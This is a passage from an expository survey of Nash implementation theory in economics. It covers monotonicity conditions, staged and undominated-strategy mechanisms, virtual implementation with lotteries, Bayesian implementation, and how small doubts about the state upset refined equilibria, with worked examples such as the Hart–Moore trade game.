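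if Cᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

Under this condition, which is stricter than Maskin's, a rule can't drop a just because a has fallen below an awkward outcome. In the example, a falls below c for agent 1 between states s and t, so ordinary monotonicity would let the rule drop a, but strong monotonicity requires the rule to keep it. The rule does keep a, and drops it only when some agent comes to prefer b to a. The outcome b is never awkward, because it wins whenever two agents rank it first.

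When there are at least three agents and every strict ranking is possible, strong monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation. The proof uses the canonical mechanism, with Cⱼ(a, θ) replacing Lⱼ(a, θ) in the single-dissent clause.

Some rules that give people a veto have no awkward outcomes. Suppose a rule accepts every outcome that all agents like at least as much as a fixed status quo. If the rule accepts outcome a, the status quo lies in every agent's lower contour set at a. The outcome agent j likes best in j's own set is therefore at least as good for j as the status quo. If everyone else ranks that outcome first, nobody prefers the status quo to it, so the rule accepts it. Ordinary monotonicity is therefore enough for this rule.

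### Conditions for every set of preferences

If only some rankings are possible, removing awkward outcomes once may not be enough. An outcome can be harmless because agent j can get something better, then become awkward when the designer removes that better alternative. Tomas Sjöström published an algorithm in 1991 that repeats the removal until no awkward outcomes remain. It begins by discarding any outcome that everyone might rank first in a state where the rule rejects it, since messages producing it would be an equilibrium there. This step can also take several rounds.

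Sjöström's condition M is strong monotonicity with its sets replaced by those the algorithm leaves. It is necessary for implementation, and with three or more agents it is also sufficient, whatever preferences are possible. When every strict ranking is possible and the rule is strongly monotonic, one round of removing awkward outcomes is enough.

Moore and Repullo had already found an equivalent test in 1990, condition μ. It requires a set B of outcomes that the mechanism may produce. It also requires, for each agent i and each a in F(θ), a set Kᵢ(a, θ) within B that contains a and nothing that i prefers to a in state θ. In every state θ′, these sets must satisfy three requirements:

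- If a is best in Kᵢ(a, θ) for every agent i, the rule accepts a.
- If c is best in Kⱼ(a, θ) for some agent j and best in B for everyone else, the rule accepts c.
- If c is best in B for everyone, the rule accepts c.

These requirements match the parts of the canonical mechanism, which are agreement, single dissent and the integer game. It is difficult to find suitable sets or prove that none exist. Sjöström's algorithm makes the test practical by constructing the sets.

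In *Implementation via Nash Equilibria*, Danilov (1992) selects the outcomes to keep instead of those to remove. An outcome c in Lᵢ(a, θ) is essential for agent i if, in some state, the rule accepts c and every outcome i likes no better than c is also in Lᵢ(a, θ). Under essential monotonicity, a rule that accepts a in state θ can drop it in another state only if some agent i prefers an essential outcome in Lᵢ(a, θ) to a in that new state.

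In Maskin's example, agent 1's lower contour set at a in state s contains a and c. The rule accepts c only when agent 1 ranks it first, and agent 1's lower contour set at c then contains all three outcomes. So c isn't essential, and only a remains, just as it did after removing the awkward outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom show that essential and strong monotonicity are equivalent whenever every strict ranking is possible. They differ when fewer rankings are possible:

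| Condition | When it is necessary | When it is sufficient, with three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Condition μ, Moore and Repullo | always | always |
| Condition M, Sjöström | always | always |
| Strong monotonicity | always | if every strict ranking is possible |
| Essential monotonicity, Danilov | if enough preferences are possible | always |

Takehiko Yamato established the results in the last row for restricted preferences in 1992. For two agents, Danilov requires essential monotonicity and also requires the rule to be close to an individually rational one, under which nobody does worse than at a status quo.

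### Rules that treat all outcomes alike

None of these refinements matters for a neutral rule, which treats all outcomes alike. If two outcomes swap places in every agent's ranking, the rule swaps them in its choice too. Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that, with at least three agents and every strict ranking possible, a neutral rule is implementable in Nash equilibrium if and only if it is monotonic. This also holds if agents may be indifferent between some outcomes.

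The proof shows that a monotonic, neutral rule has no awkward outcomes. Suppose the rule accepts a in state θ, and consider a state θ′ in which agent j likes nothing in Lⱼ(a, θ) better than c while everyone else ranks c first. Exchange a and c in every ranking. Then all agents but j rank a first, and j likes a at least as much as everything in Lⱼ(a, θ). Since a hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking compared with θ, monotonicity requires the rule to accept a. Exchanging the two outcomes again restores θ′, where neutrality requires the rule to accept c, so c isn't awkward.

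Elections usually treat candidates alike, so Moulin's theorem covers most voting rules, and those that are monotonic need no further test. The theorem doesn't cover Maskin's 1985 rule, which requires unanimity only for c, or a rule that protects a status quo.

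## Ways around monotonicity, 1988 to 1994: staged games, dominated strategies and approximation

The exact conditions for Nash implementation all include some form of monotonicity, which plurality rule, the Borda count and most single-valued rules fail. Between 1988 and 1994 economists found several ways to implement such rules. Some let the agents move in turn, some assumed that agents avoid any message that is never better than some other message and sometimes worse, and others accepted a small probability of the wrong outcome. They all still assumed that the agents know the state.

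### How a refinement removes a bad equilibrium

In Maskin's altered energy example, the authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, a rule that no mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium. Bob always ranks the fuels nuclear, oil, coal, gas. Alice prefers coal to nuclear power in state 1 and nuclear power to coal in state 2. Now consider this game:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
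| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | oil | nuclear |

In state 1, the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which yields oil. In state 2, Bottom and Right is an equilibrium and yields nuclear power, as the authority wants. But Top and Left is still an equilibrium, because Alice gets oil whichever row she picks and Bob would get coal if he moved to Right.

However, Alice has no good reason to choose Top in state 2, because Bottom gives her the same result if Bob plays Left and a better one if he plays Right. If we assume she never makes such a choice, only the equilibrium with nuclear power remains.

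Taking turns has the same effect. Suppose Bob moves first. Left yields oil and ends the game, while Right lets Alice choose between coal and nuclear power. The bad equilibrium now depends on Alice threatening to choose coal, but she wouldn't carry out that threat in state 2, so Bob can safely choose Right.

A refinement is a solution concept that keeps only some of the Nash equilibria. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain, a message that remains a best reply when an outcome rises in an agent's ranking may still become dominated, or depend on a threat that the agent no longer wants to carry out. A refinement can then discard the equilibrium even though the outcome hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking.

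Refinements can also discard an equilibrium that the designer needs. Tomas Sjöström found a rule that is implementable in Nash equilibrium but not in trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a refinement that allows for small mistakes by the other agents.

### A trade solved backwards

In a game with stages, an agent's strategy is a plan for every point at which they might have to move. A subgame is the rest of the game from a point where everyone knows all the earlier moves. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the agents never reach. If the agents move one at a time, we can find such an equilibrium by solving the last move first and working backwards.

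*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the method with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer and costs nothing to produce. Both know its value, but a court can't verify it. They want to trade at a price equal to that value.

The game has three stages:

1. The buyer reports the value. If the report is 14, the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
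2. If the report is 10, the seller can accept it, in which case the buyer pays 10 and the game ends. Otherwise the seller challenges the report.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts this offer, the third party passes the fine on to the seller. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and each of them gets the good with probability one half.

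The buyer's payoffs after a challenge are as follows:

| | True value 14 | True value 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 14 − 6 − 9 = −1 | 10 − 6 − 9 = −5 |
| Refuse the offer | 7 − 9 = −2 | 5 − 9 = −4 |

The buyer therefore accepts only if the good is worth 14.

If the value is 14 and the buyer has reported 10, the seller challenges, because a challenge earns 6 + 9 = 15 and letting the report stand earns 10. If the value really is 10, the seller doesn't challenge, because the buyer would refuse the offer and the seller would lose 9.

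At the first stage, a buyer who tells the truth gets 0, whether the good is worth 14 or 10. Lying gives the buyer −1 if the good is worth 14, and overstating the value gives −4 if it is worth 10. Truth-telling is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine in it.

The offer separates the two values because a buyer who values the good at v accepts when v − 6 > v/2, that is, when v > 12. The fine doesn't affect this choice, since the buyer pays it either way. A lying buyer ends up with 8 − F, where F is the fine, so F must exceed 8 to deter the lie. Any such fine also makes the challenge worthwhile for the seller, who gets 6 + F.

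Nash equilibrium alone can't achieve this. When the value rises from 10 to 14, trade at a price of 10 doesn't fall in anyone's ranking, because the seller cares only about money and the buyer now likes the deal better. A monotonic function would therefore have to keep the price at 10. The staged game has a bad Nash equilibrium when the value is 14. The buyer reports 10 and plans to refuse the offer, so the seller, who would lose 9 by challenging, lets the report stand. But the buyer's plan isn't credible, because once challenged, the buyer would do better by accepting.

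### What staged games can implement

The trade game is a special case of a mechanism from Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*. Two agents face a common decision and can make payments, and each one's payoff is the value of the decision plus or minus money. Agent 1 first reports their own preferences, θ₁. Agent 2 either agrees or challenges by naming different preferences, φ₁. After a challenge, agent 1 must choose between decision x with payment tₓ and decision y with payment t_y. The designer selects these so that

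u₁(x, θ₁) − tₓ > u₁(y, θ₁) − t_y and u₁(x, φ₁) − tₓ < u₁(y, φ₁) − t_y.

Agent 1 therefore picks x if the original report was true and y if the challenge was true. Agent 1 pays a large fine either way. Agent 2 receives the same amount if agent 1 picks y, but pays that amount if agent 1 picks x. If agent 2 agrees with the first report, the two swap roles and agent 2 reports. In the trade example, x is the even chance of getting the good and y is the purchase at 6.

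This mechanism implements any social choice function if the fine exceeds anything an agent could gain by lying. With more than two agents, each agent's preferences need to be known to only one other agent, who can act as the challenger. A third agent can collect the fines, so no money leaves the group.

Moore and Repullo explain why a group might want a rule that isn't monotonic. Suppose 100 households each value a bridge at $100, and the bridge costs $8,000. In a second state, one household values it at $10,000 instead. The group should build the bridge in both states and may want that household to pay more in the second. But the original plan hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic function can't raise that household's share.

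Insurance between two partners has the same difficulty. Suppose people become less willing to gamble as they get poorer. If only one partner's income falls, a fixed payment between them doesn't move down either partner's ranking relative to any gamble, so a monotonic function can't increase the payment to help the poorer partner. A staged game can use this change in attitude to risk to test a partner's claim to be poor. If challenged, the partner must choose between two gambles that a rich person and a poor person would rank differently.

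Moore and Repullo show that almost any rule is implementable in at most three stages when there are at least three agents and a divisible private good such as money. Two agents are enough if they can also destroy some of the good. The general mechanism has an integer game at every stage, and Moore and Repullo call its strategy sets "unconvincingly rich". They use it to show what is possible, and recommend simpler games for applications.

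Some rules remain out of reach without private goods. Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen found a nearly exact condition in 1990. Suppose a rule accepts a in state θ but not in state θ′. Monotonicity requires some agent to reverse their ranking of a and another outcome. Abreu and Sen require only that a chain of outcomes, a = a₀, a₁, …, aₖ₊₁, should connect a to a reversal elsewhere. Each outcome in the chain except the last has an agent attached to it, and the chain must satisfy these conditions:

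- In state θ, each of these agents likes their outcome at least as much as the next one in the chain.
- In state θ′, the last of these agents prefers aₖ₊₁ to aₖ.
- In state θ′, none of these agents has their attached outcome as a favourite.

A further technical condition covers cases where everyone but the last agent ranks the final outcome first. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, the full condition is necessary for implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it is sufficient if there are at least three agents and the social choice rule satisfies no veto power.

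In the trade game, the chain of outcomes is trade at 10, then refusal of the offer, then acceptance. When the value is 10, the seller prefers trade at 10 to refusal, and the buyer prefers refusal to acceptance. The buyer's preference reverses when the value is 14.

Plurality rule fails the test in the earlier example with seven voters. It picks a in state 1 and b in state 2, because two voters move b above c. Three voters can't start the chain because they rank a first in state 2. The other four can't start it because they rank a last in state 1, and the first voter in the chain must like a at least as much as some other outcome in that state. The chain therefore can't get from a to the reversal between b and c, so no staged game with these three outcomes implements plurality rule.

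Staged games can be much simpler than the general construction. Echenique and Núñez use one with only three moves to implement a compromise rule that isn't Nash implementable. Party 1 offers a set of policies. Party 2 either picks one of them or counters with a set at least as large, from which party 1 must choose.

Suppose policies lie between 0 and 1, party 1's ideal is 0 and party 2's is 1. If party 1 offers a set of length s, the highest policy in it is at least s. Party 2 can instead reject the offer and propose everything from 1 − s to 1, from which party 1 picks 1 − s. Party 2 can therefore secure at least the larger of s and 1 − s. Party 1 keeps this as low as possible by offering every policy from 0 to 1/2. Party 2 then picks 1/2, which is the compromise.

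These results depend on how well the agents know the state and on whether they keep to the rules. Aghion and colleagues show that the truthful equilibrium of the trade game can disappear if the two sides are even slightly unsure of the value. The agents may also renegotiate the wasteful outcomes that serve as punishments. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested Moore–Repullo mechanisms in the laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* and found that the mechanisms often failed to elicit the truth even when subjects knew the value exactly.

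### Ruling out dominated messages

A message is weakly dominated if the agent has another that is never worse, whatever the others send, and is better in at least one case. In an undominated Nash equilibrium, nobody sends a weakly dominated message. All agents can still move at the same time.

Palfrey and Srivastava (1991), in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies*, showed that this small change makes nearly every rule implementable. If a rule accepts some outcome in state θ but not in θ′, their condition requires an agent and a pair of outcomes a and b such that

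- b improves relative to a in the agent's ranking between θ and θ′, and
- the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes in θ′.

Neither a nor b needs to be an outcome the rule ever accepts. The condition is necessary for implementation in undominated Nash equilibrium, and it is also sufficient with at least three agents and no veto power. If no agent is ever indifferent between all outcomes, the condition amounts to ordinality, which excludes only rules that respond to something other than rankings.

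Plurality rule passes this test. In the seven-voter example, two voters reverse their ranking of b and c, and this reversal counts even though neither outcome won in state 1. Plurality also satisfies no veto power when there are at least three voters, because a candidate whom all voters but one rank first wins.

In the proof's mechanism, each agent reports everyone's preferences, reports their own preferences a second time, and names several numbers. If enough agents agree, the designer follows the agreement. Otherwise a modulo game selects an agent, who in some cases gets the better of two outcomes proposed by other agents. The designer uses one of that agent's two reports about themselves to judge which outcome is better.

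The second report matters only in this situation, so lying in it can only hurt the agent. The first report matters elsewhere too, but the agent can name a higher number to make the designer more likely to use the second report instead. An agent who lies in the first report and tells the truth in the second therefore always does better by naming a higher number. Each such lie is dominated by the same lie with a higher number, which is dominated in turn, so the lie has no best version.

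Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 to mechanisms of this kind, in which one message can be dominated by a second, the second by a third, and so on without end. A bounded mechanism rules this out because every dominated message is dominated by a message that isn't itself dominated. In *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (1990), Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava gave conditions for implementation with bounded mechanisms and found that nearly all economic settings meet them.

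For two people dividing goods, their mechanism is short. Each person either reports both people's preferences or proposes two possible divisions of the goods. The outcome depends on which they choose:

- If both report preferences, each person who correctly matches the other's report about themselves gets the bundle the rule would assign them under the other's report. A person who doesn't match it gets nothing.
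- If only one person reports preferences, that person gets the better of their two bundles in the proposed divisions, judged by their reported preferences. The proposer gets nothing.
- If both propose divisions, both get nothing.

Proposing divisions is dominated because it always leaves the proposer with nothing. Lying about one's own preferences is also dominated. The lie affects one's own bundle only when the other person proposes divisions, and then it can only lead to a worse choice. Both people therefore tell the truth about themselves and match what the other says. The mechanism implements any ordinal function that never leaves anyone with nothing.

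Maskin and Sjöström find it disturbing that, in this argument, a person's only reason to be truthful about themselves is that the other might propose divisions, which the theory assumes will never happen. Sjöström's 1994 mechanism avoids this problem when there are at least three agents. Each agent reports their own preferences and those of two neighbours, and the only dominated messages are lies about oneself. Once everyone rules those out, each agent does best by reporting the neighbours' preferences as the neighbours themselves report them.

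Moore and Repullo doubted that agents would reliably avoid dominated messages, especially if an equilibrium using them is better for everyone. They thought play was more predictable in simple staged games, where agents move in turn. Antonio Cabrales and Giovanni Ponti later showed that gradual adjustment can lead agents to the wrong Nash equilibrium in mechanisms that rely on weak dominance. In the energy game, for example, Alice loses nothing by continuing to choose Top as long as Bob chooses Left.

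### Approximating the rule with lotteries

Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Abreu and Sen in 1991, kept ordinary Nash equilibrium but required only virtual implementation. The outcome is then a lottery that gives the desired result with a probability as close to one as the designer likes.

The small chance of other fuels matters because it lets a change in how an agent ranks those fuels change how she ranks lotteries. In the altered energy example, suppose the authority replaces guaranteed oil with a lottery that gives oil 97% of the time and each of the other fuels 1% of the time. A second lottery moves the 1% from coal to nuclear power. Alice prefers the first lottery in state 1, when she ranks coal above nuclear power, and the second in state 2. The first lottery has therefore fallen below the second in her ranking, so monotonicity allows the rule to drop it in state 2. The same comparison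 is impossible with guaranteed oil, which includes no chance of coal to move to nuclear power.

The general argument uses expected utility, which means that agents value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose agent i likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q in state θ but prefers q in state θ′. Let r be the lottery the rule chooses in θ, and suppose it gives every outcome some positive probability. For a small enough positive number t, r + t(q − p) is also a lottery, and in either state

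uᵢ(r + t(q − p)) − uᵢ(r) = t(uᵢ(q) − uᵢ(p)).

So agent i likes r at least as much as the new lottery in state θ but prefers the new lottery in θ′. A preference reversal between any two lotteries therefore produces one involving the chosen lottery, and every ordinal rule of this kind is monotonic.

No veto power also holds automatically. When every outcome must have positive probability, nobody has a favourite lottery, because moving a little probability to a better outcome always improves the lottery. With at least three agents, none of them indifferent between all outcomes, Maskin's theorem applies. Serrano concludes that monotonicity is in this sense an extremely weak condition.

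Ordinality now refers to rankings of lotteries, which contain more information than rankings of outcomes. If Alice's second choice changes from nearly as good as her first to nearly as bad as her third, her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, but she becomes more willing to gamble on her first choice. A designer can respond to this change. But if all her utilities shrink in the same proportion, her ranking of lotteries doesn't change, so the designer still can't implement utilitarian rules.

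The designer must also be willing to carry out the lottery. In state 1 the authority would sometimes have to choose nuclear power, which it doesn't want, after the agents have revealed the state. Aghion and colleagues note that this gives the agents a reason to renegotiate even when everyone has behaved as intended. They also cite Jackson's finding that virtual implementation can fail if agents depart even slightly from expected utility. The formula above relies on expected utility to turn a reversal anywhere into one at the chosen lottery.

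### Many small decisions and a small fine

The proof through Maskin's theorem still uses an integer game. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) does without one. Its solution concept discards every strictly dominated message, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others send, then every message that is dominated among those left, and so on. The paper shows that, with three or more agents and very weak restrictions on preferences, a finite mechanism can virtually implement any social choice function under this solution concept.

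A simplified version with money works as follows. All agents send their complete messages at the same time.

1. Each agent reports their own preferences. With a small probability, the designer uses only one randomly chosen agent's report, and gives that agent whichever of two lotteries the report ranks higher.
2. Each agent also reports the whole state K times, once for each of K small decisions. Each decision has probability 1/K of determining the outcome. If all agents, or all but one, report the same state θ for a decision, that decision is f(θ). Otherwise it is some fixed outcome.
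3. The designer combines the agents' reports about themselves into a reference state. Whoever departs from it earliest in their K reports pays a fine φ, and if several agents tie for earliest, each pays it. Every departure also costs a token amount.

An agent who lies about their own preferences risks getting the worse of two lotteries. If the designer keeps the fines small enough, this risk outweighs any effect the lie could have on the fines, so such lies are dominated. Once agents have ruled out these lies, the reference state is the true state.

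Now suppose Alice is considering a false report for the first decision. If everyone else tells the truth there, her report can't change the decision, and switching to the truth saves her at least the token charge. If someone else lies there, her own lie makes her one of the earliest to depart, and switching to the truth saves her φ. The switch might change the decision, but this can cost her at most D/K, where D is the difference in value between her best and worst outcomes. Telling the truth is therefore better in every case if

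φ > D/K, or equivalently K > D/φ.

All lies about the first decision are now ruled out, so the earliest possible lie concerns the second. The same argument rules out that lie and then each later one, until only the fully truthful message remains.

If D is $1,000 and the fine is $10, the designer needs more than 100 decisions. With 101, no decision is worth more than about $9.90 to anyone, so the fine is always larger. The elimination takes 102 rounds, one for the reports about the agents' own preferences and one for each decision. A fine of $1 would require 1,001 decisions and 1,002 rounds.

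The 1992 mechanism doesn't need money, because small changes in the probabilities of a lottery can serve as fines. It also works when agents choose messages at random, because no equilibrium puts any probability on a message that iterated elimination has removed. Abreu and Matsushima showed in *Exact Implementation* (1994) that a designer who can impose arbitrarily small fines can achieve the desired outcome exactly instead of approximately. That result relies on weak dominance but doesn't depend on the order in which agents discard messages.

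Lotteries also help under iterated elimination when preferences don't have a money-like form. *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (2025) shows that finite mechanisms with random outcomes can still implement non-dictatorial functions in this case.

### Would anyone reason through a hundred rounds?

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) objected in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms* that these mechanisms rely on a controversial use of iterated elimination. Using the numbers above, suppose three agents would each gain $1,000 if the designer believed a certain false state. If they all report that state for all 101 decisions, each pays $10 and some token charges, and still comes out nearly $990 ahead.

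Alice could save her $10 by telling the truth about the first decision, because the other two reports would still determine it. But Bob and Carol can reason the same way, and if all three tell the truth about every decision, they lose the whole gain. The theory predicts that they will tell the truth, because each of them is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on through the rounds.

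In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) argued that conventional decision theory accepts this logic. The paradoxes critics had raised about common knowledge of rationality arise in games with successive moves, where a player may see an opponent make a move that a rational player would not make, and must then decide what to expect next. In the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism everyone reports at once, so nobody can observe such a move and use it to justify a dominated message.

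The reply defends the consistency of the prediction but doesn't show that people would reason this far. An agent who expects the others to keep lying until late in the sequence has little to lose by doing the same, because the fine is only $10. The designer can shorten the reasoning by raising the fine, and would need only one decision if the fine were above $1,000. But a fine that large isn't small, and the designer would also need a stronger incentive for agents to report their own preferences truthfully.

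## Agents who are unsure of the state, 1986 to 2012: monotonicity returns

The results so far assume that every agent knows the state exactly. From 1986, economists asked what a designer can fully implement when each agent knows only part of it. They later studied agents who are almost certain of the state, and found that a very small doubt can undo what designers had gained by using refinements of Nash equilibrium.

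### Private information

Suppose a state θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ) consists of one type for each agent, where θᵢ is what agent i knows privately. The agents share a prior, which assigns a probability to each state, and update it after learning their own types. In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom survey, agent i's payoff uᵢ(a, θᵢ) depends only on the outcome a and i's own type.

A strategy σᵢ gives the message that agent i sends for each type. Strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no type of any agent expects to gain by sending a different message m′ᵢ:

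E[uᵢ(h(σ(θ)), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(h(m′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θᵢ) | θᵢ].

Here E[ · | θᵢ] is an average over the other agents' types, weighted by the probabilities that type θᵢ gives them.

An agent's action in one state now depends on what the others would do in every state the agent can't rule out. The designer's goal is therefore a set F of social choice functions instead of a separate list of outcomes for each state. A mechanism implements F if every function in F results from some equilibrium and every equilibrium results in a function in F.

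One necessary condition is incentive compatibility. For every f in F, no agent can expect to gain by misreporting their type if the others report theirs truthfully. Otherwise, in any mechanism that produced f, some type of agent could gain by sending another type's message.

Another condition is closure. If it is always common knowledge which group of states the agents are in, F must include every function that follows one member of F in one group and another member in a different group. Suppose there are two states and everyone always knows which one holds. Let F contain one function that picks a in the first state and b in the second, and one that does the reverse. Both outcomes must then be equilibrium outcomes in both states. Since play in one state doesn't constrain play in the other, the agents could also reach a in both, which neither function allows.

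### Bayesian monotonicity

The third condition deals with deceptions. A deception α is a joint plan of misreporting where each type θᵢ behaves as if it were type αᵢ(θᵢ). If the agents follow α in an equilibrium meant to give f, the outcome in state θ is f(α(θ)).

In the experiment by Brown, Park and Velez, a firm with two workers faced a deception in which beginners always claimed to be experts. Each worker then gets 4. If both are truthful, a worker gets 2 when the other is a beginner and 4 when the other is an expert, which averages 3 if half of all workers are beginners. The firm could let each worker swap this payoff for a bet that pays 5 if the other reports "expert" and 0 if the other reports "beginner". If the other worker is truthful, the bet pays 2.5 on average, which is less than 3, so nobody takes it. A worker whose colleague always says "expert" gains by taking the bet, because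 it pays 5 instead of 4. The bet therefore removes the false equilibrium and keeps the truthful one, although complete rules would also have to cover the case where both workers bet.

Bayesian monotonicity requires a bet of this kind against every harmful deception. If f is in F but the function f(α(θ)) is not, there must be an agent i and a plan y, which assigns an outcome to each combination of the other agents' types, such that

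- E[uᵢ(f(θ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(y(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] for every type θᵢ, and
- E[uᵢ(f(α(θ)), θᵢ) | θᵢ] < E[uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θᵢ) | θᵢ] for at least one type θᵢ.

This is Maskin's preference reversal, with expected payoffs in place of known ones and the plan y in place of a single outcome. It requires that no type prefer y when the others are honest, and that some type prefer y when the others follow the deception.

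The proof that the condition is necessary also follows Maskin's. Take an equilibrium σ that gives f, and let each type θᵢ send the message that type αᵢ(θᵢ) sends in σ. The result is f(α(θ)), which F doesn't contain, so these messages can't be an equilibrium. Some type of some agent i therefore gains by sending another message m′. Let y(θ₋ᵢ) be the outcome that m′ produces when the others send the messages that types θ₋ᵢ send in σ. The gain is the second inequality, and the first holds because no type of agent i could gain by sending m′ in σ.

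Postlewaite and Schmeidler showed in 1986 that closure and Bayesian monotonicity are also sufficient in economies with at least three agents, provided that the others can always work out an agent's type by pooling what they know. In 1989 Palfrey and Srivastava dropped that assumption but needed a stronger form of incentive compatibility. Jackson showed in 1991 that the three necessary conditions, incentive compatibility, closure and Bayesian monotonicity, are sufficient in economies with at least three agents. For voting and other non-economic decisions, his sufficient condition combines Bayesian monotonicity with no veto power. Dutta and Sen showed that this condition isn't necessary by finding an implementable function that violates it. Their example has only two outcomes and two types per agent, but every mechanism that implements the function needs infinitely many messages.

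According to Maskin and Sjostrom, Hitoshi Matsushima found in 1993 that Bayesian monotonicity is a very weak condition when agents value money additively and the designer can use lotteries. But the designer must know the prior. If fewer than a third of workers were beginners, even a worker with an honest colleague would take the firm's bet.

### A slight doubt about one's own preferences

Complete information is at best an approximation, so a designer might want a mechanism that still works when the agents are only nearly sure of the state. In *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, Chung and Ely (2002) applied this requirement to undominated Nash equilibrium, which Palfrey and Srivastava had used to implement almost every ordinal rule.

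Their example has the same structure as the altered energy game, where Bob's Left always gives oil, and his Right gives coal if Alice plays Top and nuclear power if she plays Bottom. In state 2, the authority wants nuclear power. Alice prefers nuclear power to coal in that state, so Top is dominated and the refinement removes the equilibrium of Top and Left.

Now suppose Bob always sees the true state, but in state 1 there is a tiny chance that Alice sees the signal for state 2. When she sees that signal, she can't be quite certain that she prefers nuclear power to coal. If Bob were to play Left in state 2 and Right in state 1, Top would be better for her than Bottom, because the choice would make no difference in state 2 and Top would give her coal in state 1, where she prefers it. Top is therefore no longer dominated. However small the chance of a wrong signal, it is an undominated equilibrium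 for Alice always to play Top and Bob always to play Left, which yields oil in state 2.

Chung and Ely prove that the same thing happens in any mechanism, including those that use integer games. If a function is implementable in undominated Nash equilibrium and no bad outcome appears as information approaches completeness, the function is Maskin monotonic. The theorem assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. This always holds when preferences are strict.

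The perturbation in the proof changes only what some agents observe. Suppose a is the right outcome in state θ but not in θ′, although it falls in nobody's ranking between θ and θ′. The equilibrium that gives a in θ is still a Nash equilibrium in θ′, and the refinement can remove it only because some agents' messages become dominated there. Now suppose that when the true state is θ, there is a small probability that one of these agents, chosen at random, sees θ′ while everyone else sees θ. All other signals are correct. An agent who sees θ′ must allow for the state being θ, where the old message may do better than any message that dominates it in θ′. Preferences in each state stay the same, and no agent cares about messages for their own sake.

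### The closed-graph property

In the energy game, let π be the probability of state 1 after Alice has seen "state 2", and let d be how much more coal is worth to her than nuclear power in state 1. If Bob plays Left in state 2 and Right in state 1, Alice's expected payoff from Top exceeds her payoff from Bottom by πd, which is positive unless π is zero. A message can therefore remain undominated as the doubt shrinks toward zero and become dominated only when there is no doubt.

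Nash equilibrium doesn't have this problem in finite mechanisms. Its defining inequalities use ≥, and expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. So if a combination of strategies satisfies the inequalities as the agents' doubts shrink to zero, it also satisfies them when there is no doubt. This is called the closed-graph property. If a bad equilibrium outcome persists however small the doubts become, the mechanism must also have a bad Nash equilibrium under complete information.

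Monotonic functions can therefore pass the test. Aghion and colleagues point out that a finite mechanism is enough if its good equilibrium is strict, meaning that any deviation makes the deviating agent worse off, because a strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium when beliefs change slightly. Chung and Ely give a mechanism for three or more agents that allows unlimited integers but only finitely many outcomes. It requires slightly stronger versions of monotonicity and no veto power. It also requires that, for each agent and state, there is an outcome worse than the one the function picks.

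### How a noisy signal upsets the trade game

Staged mechanisms also rely on a refinement, subgame perfection, and have a similar problem. In the trade game, the seller can challenge a buyer who reports a value of 10 instead of 14. The buyer then receives an offer, which he accepts only if the good is worth 14 to him.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, the buyer and seller each receive a signal of the value instead of knowing it. With the noise parameter set at 0.01, both signals are correct 98.99% of the time, the buyer's alone 1%, the seller's alone 0.005%, and neither 0.005%. If the two values are equally likely and the signals differ, the buyer's is 200 times as likely to be right as the seller's.

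Suppose the buyer always reports honestly and the seller expects this. A seller who has seen "14" and hears "10" concludes that the buyer saw "10" and that the seller's own signal was almost certainly wrong. Such a buyer would refuse the offer that follows a challenge, and the refusal would cost the seller 9, so the seller accepts 10 instead. But then a buyer who has seen "14" can gain about 4 by saying "10", so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

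Allowing the players to randomise doesn't restore it. If the buyer were almost always honest and the seller almost always challenged apparent lies, a buyer who saw "14" would get about 0 from telling the truth and at most about −1 from lying. A buyer who saw "10" would get about 0 from telling the truth and −4 from overstating the value. Neither would be willing to randomise, so the buyer would always be honest, and the seller would again stop challenging.

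A different pattern of noise creates an equilibrium in which the price is always 10. Suppose that when the signals differ, the lower one is almost certainly right. In this equilibrium, the buyer always reports 10, the seller never challenges, and a challenged buyer would always refuse the offer. A buyer who had seen "14" would take a challenge as a sign that the seller had seen "10". With the noise parameter again at 0.01 and equally likely values, the odds would then be 150 to 1 that the good is worth only 10, so the buyer would do better to refuse. The seller expects this refusal and therefore doesn't challenge.

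This reasoning is impossible with complete information, because a challenge can't change the mind of a buyer who knows that the good is worth 14. Aghion and colleagues show that the equilibrium survives a standard forward-induction test, although the belief may look odd, since a seller who has seen "14" seems to have more reason to challenge. The test is whether the unexpected move could ever have benefited the player who made it, and a challenge could have benefited the seller if the buyer had accepted.

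### Bad equilibria in any staged mechanism

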